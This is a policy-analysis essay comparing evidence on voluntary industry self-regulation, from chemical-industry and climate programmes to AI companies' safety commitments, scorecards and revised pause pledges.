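The 2013 paper is a preliminary draft covering 935 plants, 409 of them in the programme. In its simplest comparison, whether members cut emissions more than non-members depends on the measure. The average member plant released about 194,000 pounds of listed chemicals into the air each year before certification and 118,000 afterwards. The non-member average fell from 98,000 to 80,000, so the drop was 58,000 pounds larger at member plants. But a few very large plants dominate these averages. Vidovic and colleagues also compared proportional changes, which give small plants as much weight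 as large ones. By that measure, emissions fell by about 46% at member plants and 50% at the others.

Adding controls did not settle whether certification reduced emissions. Certification seemed to reduce emissions measured in pounds, though the result was barely distinguishable from chance. In proportional terms, it seemed to raise them by about 5%, with a margin of error from a 12% cut to a 25% rise. One of the instrumental-variable models evidently did not work, because it implied that certification had cut emissions by 7 million pounds per plant, more than forty times what the average member plant released.

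The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds no statistically discernible effect on emissions under a variety of assumptions. This rules out a dramatic improvement, but a modest one remains possible if the margins of error resemble the draft's.

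*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied the same approach to accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues had suggested that audits help where a programme is failing, as with pollution, but add little where it already works, as with safety. The published result on pollution contradicts the claim that audits help failing programmes. The draft also found that Responsible Care no longer reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010. Either the benefit was limited to the early years, or other chemical firms had caught up.

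| Study | What it compares | Period | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Members and non-members | 1987–1996 | Slower improvement in pollution among members |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Members and non-members | 1988–2001 | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Members and non-members | 1988–2001 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Before and after compulsory audits | 1996–2010 | None discernible on pollution |
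| Li and colleagues | Before and after compulsory audits | 1996–2010 | None discernible on accidents |

The most likely reason for the disappointing result is that auditors checked whether a firm had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them. The standard set no limit on emissions, so a plant with an orderly system and high emissions could pass. The growth of regulation may also have mattered, since auditors often checked things that the law already required. Responsible Care never audited actual emissions against a fixed limit, so its result does not show that such an audit would fail.

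### ISO 14001 and firms that join early

Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard described earlier, are more favourable to audits. Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined nearly 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and estimated that certified facilities complied with the law better than they would have without joining. They controlled for each facility's past compliance, which matters because law-abiding firms may be more likely to join. *Covenants with weak swords*, their companion paper, covers emissions from more than 3,000 facilities and reports larger reductions at certified ones. They call the standard's sword "weak" because the public does not see the outside auditors' findings.

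Other researchers have been less positive. The 2013 review by Vidovic and colleagues includes a study by King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak in which certification signalled to outsiders that a firm had a management system but was not associated with lower emissions. The review also discounts several early surveys with very positive results. In some of these, the respondents were probably judging their own decision to join.

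The chemical industry modelled Responsible Care's compulsory certification on ISO 14001, but the benefit disappeared when it required nearly the same kind of audit of all its members. One difference is that firms chose ISO 14001 certification for themselves. Researchers can control for past compliance and similar factors, but not for things they can't observe, such as a manager's plan to clean up next year. The contrast suggests that part of the apparent effect of ISO 14001 comes from the kind of firm that volunteers. The ISO studies cover many industries and an earlier period, so other explanations remain possible.

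Evidence on early joiners fits this reading. The 2013 review reports that Michael Toffel and Michael Russo both found better environmental performance among facilities that adopted ISO 14001 early. They argued that environmental leaders move quickly when they see a chance to distinguish themselves. If so, joining early is a sign that a firm would have done well anyway, and a government would gain little by persuading reluctant firms to sign sooner. Russo also found that emissions fell the longer a facility had been certified, which is better evidence that the standard itself reduces emissions.

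Vidovic and colleagues expected compulsory certification to have its largest effect in the first years too. In their draft, members' emissions improved relative to non-members' only in 2009 and 2010. Those years overlap with a recession that may have affected the two groups differently. The result is also weak evidence about early joiners, since every member faced the same deadline.

### The 33/50 programme and its numerical target

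Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 programme had a specific goal. In 1991 the agency invited companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It measured both cuts from 1988, so reductions that companies had made before the programme began counted towards the target.

Researchers disagree about whether 33/50 worked, even though they use the same public data. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that participants cut their emissions by more than non-participants, but by less than the programme's goal. Several later studies also found a benefit. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found in 2006 that when emissions of the target chemicals were weighted by their danger to health, participants in several key industries had not reduced them. A company can meet a target in pounds by cutting its heaviest releases without cutting its most harmful ones.

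Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used facility-level data from 1991 to 1995 to test whether such a programme could work when participants received no specific incentive to join. They found it ineffective. Their earlier research had shown that emissions were already declining, and that studies which ignore this trend credit the programme with reductions that would have happened anyway. Studies of the programme disagree partly because they use different samples, corrections for self-selection and measures of pollution. A numerical target makes it easy to see whether emissions reached the target level, but researchers still need a comparison group to find out why.

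### Climate targets that expired in 2020

Corporate climate targets resemble the AI commitments more than Responsible Care does, because each company writes its own promise and announces it publicly. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reported that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined what happened to corporate emissions targets that ended in 2020. They used companies' answers to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's emissions from its own operations or purchased energy. They classed a target as failed if the company still reported on it at the end but had not met it, and as disappeared if the company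 stopped reporting on it before the end without having met it.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

Finnair belongs to the last group. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements in 2020 did not mention its target for that year. They contained two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

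Some companies that dropped a target had replaced it with a stricter one, so a disappearance does not always mean failure. Jiang and colleagues therefore used disclosed emissions to work out whether companies would have met the dropped targets that set an absolute level. They would have missed about 63% of them. If that share applied to all 320 companies, around 200 failures would have gone unreported, more than twice the number on record. In the energy industry, only two companies reported a failure, while about 39% let their targets disappear.

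The published count probably understates the problem. Jiang and colleagues left out companies that stopped reporting to CDP, and they classed a company as having achieved its targets if it met one and quietly dropped another. The companies in the sample reported their own progress. They were also larger and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP, so the results may be too favourable to be typical. Since the study has no comparison group of firms without targets, the 60.8% cannot be read as the share of companies that changed course because of a promise.

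The failures received little public attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of the 78 acknowledged the failure. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. The media covered three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had already admitted failing. The media did not cover any disappeared targets.

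Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices when information about failed targets came out, and no significant change afterwards in media sentiment, shareholder proposals or, in most tests, environmental ratings. The exception was that one rating agency gave lower scores to companies that had missed an unambitious target. Announcing a target, by contrast, had improved both media sentiment and environmental ratings. When companies announced targets, they thus gained the reputational benefit that club theory predicts, and they mostly kept it even if they missed the targets.

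Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell by about 4% and 6% respectively relative to the market around the time of the news stories, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Other news may have moved the shares, and two cases cannot establish a pattern. But they suggest that a company risks more by admitting a failure than by no longer mentioning its target.

Legal disclosure rules did not obviously help. In countries that required companies to publish environmental information, 57% of companies achieved their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere, mainly because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under closer scrutiny may prefer to drop a target rather than be seen to miss it, or that companies elsewhere may claim successes that nobody checks. Countries with such rules also differ from the rest in many other ways, which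 could also explain the gap. As expected, companies whose emissions the press covered heavily achieved more of their targets and dropped fewer.

### Which features have evidence behind them

None of these studies tests a serious sanction, because the programmes hardly used any. The closest evidence comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which King and Lenox contrast with Responsible Care. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful. It twice passed its findings on a member to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry also had few companies and little price competition, so the sanction may not fully explain the institute's success.

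In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists what successful programmes tend to share: pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. Later audit results fit the order of that list, since outside checks achieved little in Responsible Care without a penalty. The evidence on regulatory pressure is mixed. In the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, plants with more inspections, or in areas that broke federal air quality limits, did not emit significantly less. But these factors measure existing regulation and are a poor guide to whether firms feared a new law.

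The table lists the evidence for and against each feature. The ISO 14001 results in the first row deserve less weight than the Responsible Care results beside them, because the ISO 14001 results compare firms that volunteered with firms that did not.

| Feature | Evidence that it helps | Evidence against, or reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | ISO 14001 facilities complied better (Potoski and Prakash) and cut emissions more (*Covenants with weak swords*) | Compulsory audits had no discernible effect on pollution (Vidovic and colleagues) or accidents (Li and colleagues) |
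| Sanction | Responsible Care had none in practice and did not reduce pollution, while the nuclear industry had a regulator behind it (King and Lenox) | Accidents fell in Responsible Care without sanctions (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) |
| Specific target | Some studies found that 33/50 participants cut emissions more; 61% of companies reported meeting their 2020 climate targets (Jiang and colleagues) | Other studies found 33/50 ineffective (Vidovic and Khanna); 31% of companies let their climate targets disappear (Jiang and colleagues) |
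| Threat of law | Successful programmes often had regulation or outside pressure behind them (Tuck School of Business) | Plants under more regulatory pressure did not emit significantly less (Vidovic and colleagues), though this measures existing rules |
| Early joining | Early adopters of ISO 14001 performed better, in two studies that Vidovic and colleagues review; companies that set climate targets later had worse environmental records (Jiang and colleagues) | Early joiners may simply be better firms, so the timing need not be the cause |

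## How AI companies score against their commitments

Most of the evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises is what the companies choose to publish, the same difficulty the European Commission had with telework. Several groups of researchers have therefore turned the promises into checklists and checked them against what the companies had published. The most detailed attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more (including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir) that September, and Apple in July 2024.

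### From a promise to a percentage

The White House text contains eight commitments, but it doesn't specify how much a company must do to meet them. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the text's wording. They then searched what each company had published by 31 December 2024, such as research papers, blog posts, usage policies and the technical reports that come with new models. They ignored press reports and leaks. A company scored 1 if its own documents showed that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. A zero can therefore mean that the company didn't meet the indicator or that it met it but published no evidence.

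The seventh commitment, on research into risks to society, became four indicators. The table shows how four companies did.

| Indicator | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advances AI safety research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Advances privacy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects children | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
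| Score for the commitment | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Wang and colleagues gave Google the first point because its trust and safety team reviews products before launch. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but they gave it a zero because they found no mention of a trust and safety team. They did not count Adobe's published research on fairness as safety research. These decisions are reasonable, but another scorer could easily have made different ones.

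Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which is a bit generous. About half of the scores are ones, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, and 75.6% is only about halfway between that and perfect agreement.

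A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it meets, so commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting has seven indicators, while rewarding outsiders who report flaws has two. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average company would score 49% instead of 53% and Microsoft would overtake Google, so small differences between companies mean little.

### What the companies scored

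OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, and no other company scored above 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

In the abstract on the journal's website, Wang and colleagues give a mean score of 52% overall and 17% for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. The body of the paper gives 53.3% and 22.9%. The difference in the weight-security average comes from Palantir, which the researchers gave full marks for weight security by default because, as far as they knew, it does not develop frontier models. The 17% average and the finding that 11 companies scored zero are based on giving Palantir no points. Removing its three points also lowers the overall mean to 52.7%, which probably explains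 part of the difference between the two overall means.

The six highest scorers are the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The table below gives average scores recalculated from the published indicators, with Palantir at zero for weight security.

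| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members | Ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label audio and images made by AI | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Report publicly on models and their limits | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Share information about dangers | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
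| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 44% | 0% |

The high score for labelling is partly artificial because eight of the companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images and so got all four points automatically. With Palantir's three points and one for Amazon, at least 36 of the 256 points in the study went to companies for promises that did not apply to them. Without those cases, the average falls to just under 50%.

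Some of the other points were also easy to get. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. They all got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Points for red-teaming were harder to get, and only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for every danger that the White House text lists, including a model's ability to copy itself.

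A year after the first signing, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the original seven companies what they had done and found a broadly similar pattern. According to Wang and colleagues, six replied, and she found more progress on red-teaming and labelling than on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders.

### Early signers and Forum members

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and those that signed in September scored 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They doubt that the two extra months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off.

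The date of signing is hard to separate from Forum membership, because six of the seven July signers are the six Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is too few to settle the matter, but nothing here suggests that signing early made a difference by itself.

Forum members averaged 74.4% and the other companies 40.7%. Membership itself earned companies points on two indicators about sharing information, which explains a small part of this gap. Without those indicators, the gap shrinks from 34 points to 30.

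The Forum may also have helped its members. It publishes technical reports that are partly meant to make compliance easier, and its four founders averaged 78%, compared with 67% for Amazon and Meta, which joined later. But Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months at the cut-off, and they were 13 points ahead of IBM, the highest-scoring non-member. The Forum's help is unlikely to have produced such a large lead in that time.

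Size alone does not explain the scores well. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which were far smaller, came first and second. What a company builds probably matters more. The commitments were mainly aimed at makers of the most powerful models, and a company that mostly builds software on top of other firms' models has less to test, protect or report. The gaps are widest for rewarding outsiders, red-teaming and sharing information, and the first two fit this explanation quite well. But it does not explain every case, since Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI all develop their own models and scored between 37% and 50%.

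The remaining explanation is selection. Four companies founded the Forum in the same month that they signed the pledges, so both decisions may reflect an existing interest in safety, or in being seen to care about it. The studies of ISO 14001 found the same problem with facilities that adopted the standard early. Selection and having more to disclose seem the most likely reasons for most of the gap, but the study cannot separate them because it has no scores from before July 2023. Applying the same 30 indicators to what the companies had published by early 2023 would do much to separate them. It would also show whether the pledges had changed anything, which the present scores cannot show.

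### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies but a wider range of conduct, and relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no questions. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. They drew on company documents, news reports, test results and a survey sent to all nine companies, five of which answered. They organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they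 knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

The table gives the results and the index's data on three voluntary schemes. The Seoul column shows whether a company signed the 2024 commitments and has published a safety framework. The EU code is a set of guidelines companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The G7 process involves a long public questionnaire about companies' safety practices.

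| Company | Grade (score out of 4.3) | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | G7 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Signed, published | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Signed, published | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Signed, published | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Signed, published | Declined | No |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | Signed, not published | No public position | No |
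| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | Not signed | No public position | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Signed, published | Safety and security chapter only | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Not signed | No public position | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Signed, not published | Signed | No |

OpenAI's grade is C in the institute's tables but C+ in its text. The C is consistent with the other eight companies' grades, since each company gets the highest grade whose minimum score it reaches, and OpenAI's score is below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

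The three companies that took part in all three schemes have the three best grades. Among the rest, there is little relation between signing and grade. Mistral, which signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, came last, three places below Alibaba Cloud, which signed neither. One reviewer dismissed signatures by companies without a framework as "generic and used only as a reference".

These grades only loosely measure whether companies keep their promises. Reviewers also considered military contracts, performance on safety tests and lawsuits over suicides, which most of the promises do not cover. They marked companies down for weakening earlier pledges to pause development, but a company that had promised very little and kept its word could still fail. The index is better evidence of how a group of concerned experts rates the companies' overall conduct.

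The institute's own position also affects the index. It chose the indicators and the reviewers, and some reviewers run advocacy groups. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether its leaders endorsed an October 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A company whose leaders oppose a ban has not broken a promise by not endorsing the statement. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but outsiders cannot tell how much they affected the results, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The evidence is public, so readers can check the facts the reviewers relied on.

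### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to score because every signatory promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists the other twelve in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

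The number was still twelve in September 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). More than a year and a half after the deadline, two fifths of the signatories had not produced even a document.

The commitment requires companies to publish a framework and to set thresholds in it for intolerable risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, checked the original sixteen signatories in February 2025. Its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), reported that most of them, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment. Both companies are on METR's list of those with frameworks, so counting frameworks makes compliance look better than checking their contents does.

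In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who have worked at the research non-profit SaferAI, examined the contents of the twelve frameworks in much more detail. They scored the frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

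These percentages are much lower than OpenAI's 83% on the White House commitments, but they measure something different. Wang and colleagues assessed whether a company had done what it promised, and accepted fairly modest evidence. Stelling and colleagues compared the promise itself with good practice in industries that have managed serious risks for decades, which they call an aspirational benchmark. A company could follow its framework completely and still score 18%. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

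Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two companies in all three studies, though not always in the same order. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six domains. The order of the lower-ranked companies depends on what researchers measure. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, an independent project that also considered safety research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

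Hardly anyone has scored whether AI companies follow their own frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to how new the frameworks are, the lack of public information and the absence of standard outside audits. The index includes an entry on implementation, but Anthropic's entry, "substantially implemented", comes from the company's own survey answer. The frameworks also keep changing, and Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. A score can therefore soon be out of date without readers noticing.

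### When the score and the practice differ

All these studies depend heavily on what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they were doing, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company that behaves well but discloses little may therefore score low.

Scores are most likely to understate what companies do on weight security, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help an attacker. IBM sells security services, including protection against insider threats, but it scored zero because it does not clearly state that it uses them for its own models. Google got no point for its security practices around weights because it had published nothing about them for its Gemini models. Both companies very likely have some protection for their models. The 17% average is good evidence that companies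 disclose little, but much weaker evidence that their models are easy to steal. The Future of Life Institute left spending on weight security out of its index for the same reason.

OpenAI's high score shows how the opposite error can occur. The company got full marks for red-teaming, mainly because of the report it published with its o1 model in 2024. Earlier that year, OpenAI had squeezed internal tests of another model, GPT-4o, into one week, according to a Washington Post article cited in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and an insider said, "We basically failed at the process." Wang and colleagues could not count this because they scored only each company's flagship model and excluded press reports. These rules treat companies equally, but they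 allow a well-written report to earn full marks regardless of how the company tested its previous model.

OpenAI also got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Wang and colleagues wrote that the company had expanded its reward programme to include problems with its models, citing a 2023 OpenAI document. But in 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that the programme excluded such problems. He also said that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded important safety concerns, such as jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its rules). All three companies got at least one point for their programmes. The commitment is worded so loosely that a programme can meet it without covering much.

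Scores for frameworks can mislead in the same way. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. They scored the framework as written, so the broken promise did not lower the score.

The Future of Life Institute uses news reports and surveys, which can reveal some of these failures. But journalists investigate famous companies more than obscure ones, and the institute still has to assume that official statements are true. Scores based on disclosure may also become less informative as companies get used to them, because it is usually easier to gain a point by publishing another document than by changing how they test or protect their models.

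## How AI safety commitments have changed since they were made

Scores describe a single moment, but AI developers can rewrite their policies at any time. Anthropic and OpenAI keep older versions online, so readers can trace some promises from their first wording to the point where they became hard to keep.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise is the easiest to track, because anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by February 2025. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, months before they signed in Seoul, so their compliance is no evidence that the promise changed anything.

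xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in time. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, the draft consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version followed in August 2025, six months late. Writing such a document costs very little compared with training a model, so expense hardly explains why eight of the twenty signatories never produced one.

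### From a firm promise to a conditional one

A more demanding promise is to stop developing a model, or withhold it, if it reaches a danger threshold before the safeguards are ready. The table compares the original and current versions of this promise at the two companies whose wording is easiest to trace.

| Company | First version (2023) | Version in force in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards are not in place before a model reaches the next danger level | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards that it does not yet match |
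| OpenAI | Only models that score "high" or below after safeguards "can be developed further" | "Halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, with an exception if a rival acts carelessly |

The summary of the first version of Anthropic's policy comes from *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it still described its commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

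OpenAI's revision made some parts of its framework stricter and others looser. Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model could reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". In the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), doing so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" is enough. A model can meet that test sooner, so the duty to halt applies earlier. But OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework. In 2023 it promised that independent outsiders would audit its test results. It now promises outside evaluation only if it decides that a model warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available.

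The evidence is thinner for Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made the pledge depend on competitors. Its summary does not compare the old and new wording. In its main recommendations, the institute asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change, but not Meta or OpenAI, so the finding about Meta is the least certain. The institute is itself a campaigner, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out, but readers can check the claims about Anthropic and OpenAI against those companies' documents.

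### How the competitor clauses work

OpenAI's clause is an exception to the rule that dangerous models need strong safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements only if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

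Anthropic's clause works the other way round, requiring the company to delay only in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

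In a third situation, a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, but has no duty to delay.

Suppose two careful developers and one careless one are about to build highly capable models. Neither duty to delay in Anthropic's policy would apply, because Anthropic has no clear lead and one competitor lacks strong safeguards. OpenAI could relax its safeguards, but only after the careless developer had built or released its model, and it would have to keep them stronger than that developer's.

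The clauses also differ when nobody knows what the third developer is doing. OpenAI's safeguards stay at full strength unless it can confirm that the exception applies, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay doesn't begin until it can confirm that the condition is met. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since AI companies keep much of their work secret, this difference may matter more than anything else in the two texts.

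When Anthropic dropped the old promise, it added others that are easier to check and much easier to keep. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, grade itself publicly on a list of safety goals, and commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with riskier rivals, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

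In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Anthropic already had that freedom, and the clarification does not commit it to pausing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

### Reasons for the change, and the reply

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone may not make anyone safer. If careful developers stop while others continue, the company argues, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

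The other argument is that danger thresholds proved hard to define and test. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher), though he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

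The argument against pausing alone is sound. It is the free-rider problem again, and it shows that an unconditional promise can turn out to be the wrong one. But it only justifies an exception for when careless rivals are close behind, which is roughly the exception OpenAI wrote. It does not justify letting the duty to delay lapse whenever Anthropic is unsure about its competitors. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of a problem. It already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

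Difficulty defining thresholds is a good reason to change the tests or have someone else judge them, but a weaker reason to remove the consequence of crossing a threshold. As Karnofsky argues, the consequence also affects the tests, because staff have less reason to find a dangerous capability if finding it would stop the company's work. Corporate climate targets may show a similar effect, as more of them disappeared in countries with disclosure rules. However, the pressure on staff is this strong largely because the company evaluates itself, and under Anthropic's new policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

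Critics reply that a promise gives no assurance if its maker can rewrite it under pressure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that Anthropic had clearly presented the original policy as unconditional and that making it depend on others was a "massive" change. Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

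The critics' prediction proved correct for Anthropic in February 2026, when the company's change of policy showed that it could not be counted on to pause in a close race. But the promise may still have had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says its earlier policy was a "forcing function" that got safety work finished, which is plausible, though the evidence is the company's own account. The company also made the change openly and explained it, unlike the companies that quietly dropped their climate targets.

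Companies now also write separate documents to comply with the law. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a thinner document for this purpose instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document in May and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A company that does this can make ambitious promises elsewhere without risking a fine for breaking them, but regulators can enforce only the less ambitious document.

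### Tests and reports at release

Companies also promise to test new models and publish what they find. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It kept that promise for Opus 4.6, publishing the report in February 2026.

Anthropic had followed an earlier rule, to test its models every three months, less exactly. A review of the policy's first year found that the most recent tests were three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders know about the delay only because Anthropic reported it. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair, and then extended the interval to six months.

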